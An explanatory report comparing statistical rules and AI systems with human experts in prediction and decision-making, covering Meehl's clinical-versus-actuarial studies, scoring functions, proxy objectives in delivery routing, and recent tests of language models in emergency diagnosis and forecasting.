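# Do data-driven optimisers decide better than people, and what limits their advantage?

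## The question and the terms it needs

A data-driven optimiser is a system that learns from data how to score highly on a stated objective and chooses its predictions or actions accordingly. American courts use small ones to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Social networks use large ones to order a feed, and delivery firms use them to plan the day's rounds. The comparison with human experts goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book weighing statistical formulas against the judgement of clinicians.

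This report examines the claim that a system trained on data for one specific task will make decisions in it more precisely and consistently than a person. Statisticians can define "precisely" and "consistently" exactly, but those definitions cover only predictions. "Decision" is harder to define because a decision includes more than a prediction.

This report uses delivery routes as a running example because they are familiar and some of the data are public. Each morning, a person or a program has to decide the order of the stops on a route. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. In the training portion of the data, an average route has 148 stops and about 240 packages, and takes about eight hours.

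### The four steps of a decision

Ordering the stops takes four steps, though a dispatcher with twenty years in the job may not separate them. Prediction is estimating how long each leg will take at that hour and whether the customer at stop 60 will be in. Valuation is judging which outcomes are better, such as whether finishing ten minutes sooner is worth double-parking on a bus route. Choice is using those predictions and values to pick an order of stops. Monitoring is noticing when the predictions, the values or the available options no longer fit the circumstances, for example because a bridge has closed or half the parcels turn out to be urgent medicines.

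In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use the standard form from decision theory, where a decision is the choice of an action from a set, and the payoff depends on the action and on an uncertain state of the world. A prediction narrows down the state. The standard form assumes the payoffs are known, but they ask where the payoffs come from, and use the word "judgment" only for the work of finding them out. In their example, a bank approves a card payment if it is certain the payment is honest and refuses it if it is certain of fraud. When the bank is uncertain, it needs to know the probability of fraud, what it costs to turn away an honest customer, and what it costs to let a thief through.

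Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only people can do this work. That assumption is somewhat dated, since AI developers now train reward models (learned models that score a system's outputs or actions during training) partly on people's stated preferences. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes a distinction that still holds. A machine can check work against a criterion, but working out which grounds matter in the situation and deciding whether they justify committing an organisation to act are separate activities. Reducing the effort of checking does not reduce the effort they require by the same amount.

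Firms also separate the steps in practice. Amazon reported in May 2026 that its scientists use machine learning to predict how much energy an electric delivery van will need on a route, and mathematical modelling to plan the routes.

The standard form takes the list of states, actions and payoffs as given and has no symbol for monitoring, although monitoring on the road is continuous. Amazon has acknowledged that news of a road closure could once take several weeks to reach its routing software, while drivers lost time finding a way round. A planner in that position can correctly minimise travel time over a map that still includes the closed road.

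### What "more accurate" means

A little notation keeps the steps apart. The hat on Û follows the statisticians' habit of marking an estimate or stand-in.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| x | features: the recorded facts about a case | addresses, parcel sizes, promised time windows, past travel times between stops |
| y | outcome: what then happens | how long the round takes, which parcels arrive, whether the driver gets hurt |
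| a | action | an order of stops |
| U(a, y) | true value: how good the result is, counting everything the people affected care about | time, cost, safety, a customer who is not annoyed |
| Û(a, y) | objective: the quantity the system maximises | minus the total route time |

U is only a placeholder for the concerns of the firm, the driver and the customer. Nobody has written it down, and the three may disagree about it.

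Write p for a prediction of y from x. Before anyone can grade predictions, someone has to choose a target, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, and a scoring function S(p, y), which turns each pair of prediction and recorded outcome into a penalty. Accuracy over N cases is then the average penalty, with low numbers good:

(1/N) × [S(p₁, y₁) + S(p₂, y₂) + … + S(p_N, y_N)]

Changing S can change which forecaster counts as more accurate. Suppose one leg of a round takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, when a freight train blocks the crossing. One forecaster always predicts 10 minutes, and another always predicts 15, the long-run mean. If the penalty is the size of the error, the forecaster who predicts 10 has the lower average penalty, 5 against 9. Squaring the error punishes big misses more, and the forecaster who predicts 15 then has the lower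 average, 225 against 250.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, makes the point more starkly with a simulated asset price. Under absolute error, a forecaster who knows the exact process behind the price and reports its mean scores slightly worse than a "pessimist" who gives the same tiny number every day. Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring function in advance or asking for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a scoring function suited to it.

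Consistency means that cases with identical features get identical predictions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) treats this as one of the rules of Meehl's contest, and a fixed formula always follows it. A dispatcher may predict seven and a half hours for a round on Monday and eight and a half for the same round on Friday. Some of that difference is noise, meaning variation in judgements of like cases that does not track any real difference between them. Some of it may be private information, meaning facts that the dispatcher knows but that are not in the data, such as a street market on Fridays. An observer cannot tell which it is from the recorded features alone. Consistency is not worth much by itself, since a formula that predicts eight hours for every route is also consistent.

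Accuracy and consistency in these senses are properties of p. To get from p to an action, a data-driven optimiser picks the a with the highest expected objective, E[Û(a, y) | x, a]. This is the average of Û over the outcomes that could follow action a in a case with features x, each weighted by its predicted probability. The people affected would want the a with the highest E[U(a, y) | x, a]. With M for the machine and H for the human, the claim that the machine does better splits in two:

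- on prediction: average S(p_M, y) < average S(p_H, y)
- on decisions: average U(a_M, y) > average U(a_H, y)

Either can hold without the other. Take an invented case in which route A will last 460 minutes and route B 480. On A the driver crosses a main road on foot twelve times, on B never. A planner predicts both durations to the minute and, minimising time, picks A. A dispatcher guesses 490 minutes for A and 440 for B, which is poor forecasting, and picks B. Who decided better depends on what a crossing costs. If the people concerned would accept three extra minutes of work to avoid each one, A costs the equivalent of 496 minutes and B was right. At one minute each, A costs 472 and the planner was right. The break-even is 1 minute 40 seconds per crossing, and no quantity of travel-time data contains that threshold's real-life counterpart, the price people actually put on a crossing. (If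 B was right, the dispatcher was also lucky. Over a year of mornings, forecasts that bad would waste a good deal of time.)

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that researchers have only occasionally said that a prediction should suit the decision it is used for, even though the idea sounds obvious.

### Proxies, unmodelled values and open environments

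A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. Total route time, for example, is easy to record and is related to what the firm, the driver and the customer want. Merchán and colleagues note that most routing research minimises an explicit quantity of this kind. When Amazon (2021) launched its routing challenge with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it acknowledged that a route's quality depends on more than length, duration and cost. It therefore asked entrants instead to propose sequences as close as possible to good ones that experienced drivers had followed.

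Resemblance to experienced drivers is also a proxy, as is the "high quality" label on the routes, which the organisers derived from delivery defects, route attributes, and considerations of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The new proxy may well be better than the old one, but a gap between Û and U remains. Targets can be proxies too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that studies of criminal risk tools often count re-arrests or new convictions as reoffending, although many crimes go unreported. The harm from a gap depends partly on how strongly the system optimises the proxy. This is the subject of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

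An unmodelled value is something people care about that the objective does not represent. It may be missing because nobody thought of it, nobody wanted to pay to measure it, or nobody can write it down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, say that people exercise judgment where they cannot describe the objective in code. The road crossings in the invented example have a real counterpart. Gurley, in *Amazon's cost-saving routing algorithm makes drivers walk into traffic*, reports that Amazon's app grouped addresses on both sides of a street or highway into one stop and directed drivers to cross on foot. An Amazon spokesperson denied that drivers frequently jaywalk across busy intersections or run across high-speed rural highways. However often drivers make such crossings, an objective that measures only minutes omits the risk.

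Drivers' behaviour gives only weak evidence of such values. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) describes drivers who depart systematically from the shortest-time tour by grouping stops into zones. MIT News lists things drivers know that existing models miss, such as where to park and which stops are convenient to serve together. But couriers also depart from the plan for worse reasons. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) traced many departures by couriers in Shanghai to a tendency to favour the nearest next stop, which they count as inefficiency. A departure from the plan may therefore reflect a value the model leaves out, information only the driver has, or a mistake, and it takes further evidence to tell which.

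An open environment is a setting whose possible situations, actions and consequences nobody can list in advance. A setting can be very large without being open. According to a scientist whom Amazon quotes, the possible combinations of packages and vans at a single delivery station outnumber the atoms in the universe, but a program can describe any one of them and a solver can search among them. The street outside is open because things happen there that the data have no column for, such as an underpass flooding or a resident asking the driver to call an ambulance. The planner's list of actions may not include abandoning the round.

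### Four kinds of system

Systems differ in how many of the four steps they take over from people. A scoring formula takes over one, adding up a few weighted facts to produce a prediction. American judges use one such formula, the Public Safety Assessment, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It has nine factors, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say their weights appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard statistical fit for yes-or-no outcomes), rounded to whole numbers. Someone still has to say what level of risk counts as high, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a normative matter, and the judge still makes the release decision. A delivery firm might use a scoring formula to predict the chance that nobody answers the door.

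A learned ranking system makes predictions about many options and uses them to put the options in order. X, formerly Twitter, documents the system behind its For You feed. A transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, estimates the probabilities that a user will engage with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the same arrangement in the version the company published in 2023.

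The weights express how much each user response is valued, and a better model of what users will click on does not determine how much a click should count. After X's January 2026 release, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* observed that outsiders could tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not how strongly. The August 2026 release includes parameters for weighing the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

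A driving system also acts, and Agrawal and colleagues cite self-driving vehicles as a case of full automation, in which data collection, prediction and action all happen without a human in the loop. Each action affects the features the system receives next, because a van that brakes late ends up in a different situation on the road from one that brakes early. The setting is also open, so part of the monitoring has to happen on board, within seconds.

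A language model is a program that generates text, and a language-model agent is one that can use tools such as a browser, a code editor or a mailbox. It receives a goal in words and can choose actions that nobody listed beforehand. If the goal is to get today's parcels out, the agent might write a routing program, message customers about their time windows or rebook a van. An instruction that short leaves most trade-offs unstated, so the agent takes on some of the valuation and monitoring as well as the choice.

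Such an agent is data-driven, but not purely in the old sense. The statistical rules in Meehl's comparison, as Recht describes them, use rates of past events, such as the share of prisoners with certain features who broke parole. Meehl compared those rules with expert opinion. A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of a text. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* relays a point from the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton that developers build these models almost entirely on human data such as books, websites and forums. The model therefore learns to predict what people wrote, including judgements that may be mistaken. If a driver posts that a certain estate is impossible after four o'clock, the model learns to continue text of that kind whether or not a van ever got stuck there.

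Developers then train the model further to increase its reward, a numerical score for its outputs or actions. Some rewards come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others come from a reward model fitted to human ratings, so human judgement enters a second time, as part of the objective. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore have to measure an agent's consistency before claiming that it matches a formula's.

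A trial of this agent against the dispatcher would therefore involve human judgement on both sides. Much of the agent's training material on delivery came from people who do the dispatcher's kind of work, and its reward may have come from raters who had never driven a van.

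## Why a statistical rule beats expert judgement on a fixed question

Meehl's comparison was simpler than a trial of a language-model agent against a dispatcher would be. He asked how best to combine the facts in a file, such as a parole applicant's record, test scores and interview notes, into a forecast. A clinician reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an impression, while a statistical method applies a table or an equation to the same facts.

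In Recht's account, the statistical rule and the expert are compared on a question that has only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Both get the same machine-readable data and are judged by their average performance over many cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

He also allowed human impressions into the formula, so long as somebody wrote them down. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, in which Wittman built a scale from 30 items. Most were clinical judgements, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, and the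 psychiatric staff, meeting in conference, for 52%. Much of what went into the scale was psychiatric opinion, so the difference came largely from how each side combined the information.

### The record since 1928

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Expert opinion determined what counted as favourable, and every factor had equal weight. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors went back to crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

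Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, though accounts differ on how many men and psychiatrists were involved. Grove and Meehl report 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and trace the figure of 1,000 men, which Recht also gives, to a slip in Meehl's book. Recht reports results for two psychiatrists. When they expected a man to succeed on parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, against 86% for Burgess's count of favourable factors. When they expected him to fail, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, against 51% for the count. The count therefore roughly equalled the better psychiatrist at each kind of forecast. It also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided, presumably the hard cases.

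*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. An earlier summary of the same studies by Grove and Meehl counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, mechanical methods were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64.

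*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and found 67 studies spanning 56 years. In its most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Recht counts the statistical method as better in 52% of those comparisons, about equal in 38% and worse in 10%.

Experts therefore won somewhere between one study in 17 and one in six. Grove and Meehl found no speciality or type of clinician that explained the eight studies in which experts won. They attributed those results to sampling error and to clinicians having had more information than the formula. Experience and training made little or no difference, and Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview.

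In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout turn this record into a "Golden Rule": given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do, and typically more so. That is a fair summary of the average study. But about half of the studies were ties, and Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because formulas usually cost less, which is unrelated to accuracy.

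Hit rates can also mislead. A doctor with a lower threshold for diagnosing disease than a rule will catch more cases and raise more false alarms, even if both would rank the patients' risk in the same order. According to *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015), differences between rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds, and the better method for a given condition depends on the benefits of true positives and the harms of false positives.

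### What scoring by averages settles

Recht argues that statistical rules come out ahead almost by definition. The argument takes only a few lines. Let y be 1 if a parolee stays out of trouble and 0 if he does not. Put everyone with the same recorded facts x into one group, and let n(x) be the size of the group and q(x) the share of its members for whom y turned out to be 1. Under Meehl's consistency rule the whole group gets one prediction, p(x). The average penalty is then

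the sum over all groups of (n(x)/N) × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)]

The best p(x) minimises the expression in square brackets, so it depends only on the group's rate, q(x), and the scoring function. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, the best prediction is q(x) itself. If the penalty is the absolute size of the gap, the best prediction is 1 when q(x) is above a half and 0 when it is below. Anyone who knows the rates can therefore work out the best prediction mechanically. Nobody knows the rates for future cases, so a rule uses the rates from past cases and works only as far as future cases resemble them.

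Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. He considers Meehl's comparison rigged in favour of the statistical method that won, because both sides had agreed to a statistical test.

Some psychologists rejected the test itself. Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or go straight, and we could tell which if we knew his life fully. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded or one with five loaded. He will either live or die, but the odds still give him a reason to prefer the gun with one loaded chamber.

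They take the difficulty of choosing the group more seriously. An insurer estimating Meehl's risk of death could start from the rate for white men aged 75, his age at the time. The estimate rises with his damaged heart valve, falls with his daily five-mile walk and rises again with his enlarged left ventricle. Each figure is a correct rate for its group. Narrower groups fit the individual better but contain fewer people, so their rates are less stable, and no formula determines when to stop narrowing. In Recht's derivation, somebody has already made that choice by deciding what goes into x.

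The algebra explains less of Meehl's finding than the word "rigged" implies. It limits how well anyone can do with the recorded facts, but it doesn't show that clinicians fall below that limit. A clinician who had learned each group's rate from long experience would do as well as a perfect table. The derivation also doesn't fit most of the studies, because it assumes that both sides have the same x. Grove and Meehl report that in most of their studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and that the formula never had more information than the clinicians. With extra facts a clinician can split the groups more finely, and the best achievable average over finer groups is never worse. Clinicians could therefore have beaten the formula, and a good catch would have improved their average like any other correct forecast, but they seldom won.

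Recht's argument weakens the broader idea that statistical rules are better at judgement in general, because people had to reduce the problem to a few outcomes, a list of features and a penalty before rules and experts could be compared. Why experts then do worse on the reduced problem is an empirical question, and the answer lies largely in how they combine facts.

### Noise and private information

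An invented example using the Brier score separates two reasons a judge's forecasts can differ from a rule's. In a group of parolees, 70% succeed, and the rule forecasts a 0.7 chance of success for everyone. Its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. A judge reads the same files and forecasts 0.5 for half the group and 0.9 for the other half.

Suppose the split depends only on the judge's mood or the order of the files. In a group with a 70% success rate, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both score 0.25 on average, so the judge does too. The judge's average forecast of 0.7 is exactly right, so the extra penalty of 0.04 comes entirely from noise, the scatter of the forecasts around that average.

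Now suppose that the judge says 0.9 for men who have a relative willing to house them, a fact missing from the data, and that these men do succeed 90% of the time while the others succeed 50%. The forecasts of 0.9 now score 0.09 on average, the forecasts of 0.5 still score 0.25, and the judge's overall score is 0.17. The judge's words and numbers are the same as before, but they now contain private information, so the judge beats the rule.

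Since the files look the same either way, a researcher has to sort the men by what the judge said and count the successes in each pile. (For bail decisions this is harder, because courts never learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved.)

Real judges presumably mix the two. If the judge puts each man in the correct half with probability k, the average score is 0.17 + 0.16 × (1 − k), which equals the rule's 0.21 when k is three quarters. A judge who sorts two men in three correctly has real private information but still scores about 0.22, worse than the rule, because he is overconfident in a fairly weak signal. If he said 0.77 and 0.63 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, he would score about 0.206 and beat the rule.

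This may have happened to the college counsellors in a 1943 study by Sarbin, which Grove and Meehl recount. The counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after seeing their test scores, reading an eight-page form about their home and hobbies, and meeting them in person. An equation that used only two of the facts available to the counsellors, the aptitude score and the high-school record, predicted grades as well as they did for women and better for men.

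### Models of judges, and equal weights

If noise makes judgements less accurate, removing it should improve them even where nobody has outcomes to learn from. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He compared both the ratings and the weighted sums with the actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

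In 86% of the pairs, the model did better than the psychologist whose ratings it was built from. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

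A model of this kind applies a person's policy without the bad days, but it also throws away any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg writes the net gain in correlation as

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well one can predict the psychologist's judgements. G is the agreement between those two weighted sums. C is the agreement between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it picks up the psychologist's more complicated insights. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model of the psychologist therefore gained about 0.07 by being consistent, which was more than the roughly 0.05 it lost by missing the psychologist's insights.

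Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. An organisation that can collect many opinions on every case can therefore remove much of this error without a formula.

Inconsistency was also the smaller part of the problem. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Applying the psychologists' own weights more consistently closed little of that gap.

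In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked whether those weights contained any expertise. He and a colleague, Corrigan, put the variables on a common scale and kept only whether each should raise or lower the prediction, so that better grades always raised it. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome for four of their five data sets.

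| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
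| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights beat both. Weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same ranking. Even if two variables X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y are positively related. Fitting the weights to outcomes also introduces error, and Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal ones.

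Burgess faced an extreme version of this shortage. His 21 yes-or-no factors define more than two million possible groups, but he had only 3,000 men, so he could not have looked up a rate for each group, as one would in Recht's derivation. Counting the favourable factors was a workable substitute, though not always the best one. Across their 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted equations did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

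People still have to choose the variables in an equal-weight formula and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks expertise lies in these choices, and that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. His best illustration is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the separate features they had coded from the same biopsies did.

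How people code the variables matters a good deal too. Dawes knew of one published case in which models of judges had failed. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they classified 74% correctly, against 72% for models of them. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had a few extreme values, and 72% of the models came out ahead of their loan officers. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, on its own, got 80% of the firms right.)

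### The broken leg

Clinicians can object that an equation misses rare facts that should change its prediction, a problem Meehl himself raised in 1954. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but on Friday morning somebody learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. It would be foolish to stick to the equation. Such facts are too rare to be included in the formula, but Grove and Meehl concede that many different rare facts could collectively affect a sizable share of cases.

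Meehl replied that if a clinician says a case is different, somebody should count how often the clinician has been right when saying so, and "always the actuary will have the final word." Grove and Meehl add that the clinician and the formula are right equally often where they agree. So if clinicians were usually right where the two disagreed, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. Most exceptions are also harder to judge than a leg in a cast, which anyone can verify and everyone knows will interfere with an evening out. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner may be wrong about the change and about its effect.

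However, the arithmetic covers all disagreements, including those that involve no special fact. Grove and Meehl point out that many may come from clinicians weighting the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. For example, a hypothetical clinician might depart from the formula in 20 cases out of 100. Four are true broken legs, and the clinician gets all of them right. The other 16 are noise, and the clinician gets five right. Across the 20 cases, the clinician is right in nine and the formula in 11. If the clinician had departed from the formula only for the four broken legs, they would have got four more cases right than the formula did.

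Telling this clinician never to depart from the formula would therefore waste something valuable. Grove and Meehl advise clinicians to accept that the formula generally does better and to overrule it only on strong grounds. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested whether people can in practice keep to the clear exceptions.

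## How current AI systems compare with human experts

Meehl left open-ended questions to the experts. Diagnosing a new emergency patient is one of these, because the facts are in a nurse's hurried note and the answer could be any of thousands of diseases. A formula like Burgess's cannot be used on such a case. A language model can, because its input and output are ordinary text, and researchers have now tested such models on questions of this kind.

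### Diagnosing emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran six experiments comparing doctors with OpenAI's o1 series of models, which date from late 2024. OpenAI has since released stronger models, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well as o1.

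Five of the experiments used written cases. In one, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one for 78% of 143 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its first suggestion was right for 52%. The model might have seen some of these cases in training, but it did nearly as well on those published after its training data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% for the earlier ones), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

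Another experiment tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, using five cases and a marking scheme that 25 physicians had helped develop. The model's median score was 89%. In an earlier study, doctors with their usual reference tools scored 34%, and doctors who could also consult GPT-4, an older model, scored 41%. The latter result concerns how well doctors work with AI, which is a separate question.

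On six older diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the doctors scored 74%, but with so few cases the gap was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients, picked at random from those admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency department. The model and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text from three stages of each patient's visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each stage. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method more fully.

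Two other specialists, who also co-wrote the study, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that it contained the exact diagnosis, without knowing who or what had written it. To hide the source, the researchers put all the lists into one format and spelled out the abbreviations. This seems to have worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" about the source of 84% of the lists and the other did so for 94%. The two gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences.

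The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | What the text included | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | nurse's note, main complaint, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
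| Admission to a ward or intensive care | admitting team's examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission its lead had fallen to two, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. Two doctors are also a small sample, and neither was an emergency physician.

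A text-only test leaves out much of what a doctor at the bedside would use, such as how distressed a patient sounds or what a scan looks like. It also relies on work people had already done, because a nurse or doctor had examined each patient and decided what was worth writing down. The triage text even included a presumptive diagnosis. By the time of admission, everyone was reading the treating team's own assessment, which may be partly why the scores converged. As in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the model combined observations that people had made, though nobody had to code them for o1.

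The scoring also leaves out most of the decision. A list with the right diagnosis in fifth place could get full marks, with no penalty for the four wrong ones above it. In *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, eWeek quotes Brodeur's warning that a model could name the right disease and still suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so the study cannot show whether the model would have recognised people who could safely go home.

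### Forecasting public events

The hospital study used the opinion of two well-informed doctors as its answer key. Forecasts of public events can be scored more objectively, by whether the event happened. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. "Market" questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on things like elections. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The overall score is adjusted for difficulty and runs from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50.

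AI systems have quickly narrowed the gap with expert forecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on ForecastBench, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, scoring about 0.039 against 0.059 for the AI systems, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). A forecaster who always gave an 80% chance to what then happened would score about 0.04, and one who always gave 76% would score about 0.058.

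Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On one mid-2026 leaderboard, the superforecasters' median was still first with 69.3 out of 100, and a model from Lightning Rod, another AI developer, was fourth with 67.7.

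"Statistically indistinguishable" is a fairly weak claim. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equality but also with a modest difference in either direction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust statistically for people and machines having answered different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually match the human score by luck.

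Luck is a less convincing explanation now that systems from several developers have reached the same range. People and AI systems have also competed on identical questions. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the tournament, had projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters only by mid-2027. The Cup doesn't show that this has already happened, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions look only about four months ahead. Together, the two sources make rough parity on short-range questions likely, but they don't establish that AI is ahead of the best people.

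Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that AI systems do so well because they need judgement less than people do, though their judgement is generally worse. A person short of time guesses at many of the steps in a forecast, whereas an AI system can look up past rates for almost all of them. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's files. Meehl's statistical method also relied on past rates, but someone had to compile them in a table first.

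Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. A dispatcher choosing between two routes, for example, has to estimate how long each would take, though the van will drive only one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in about November 2025, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts the blog consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

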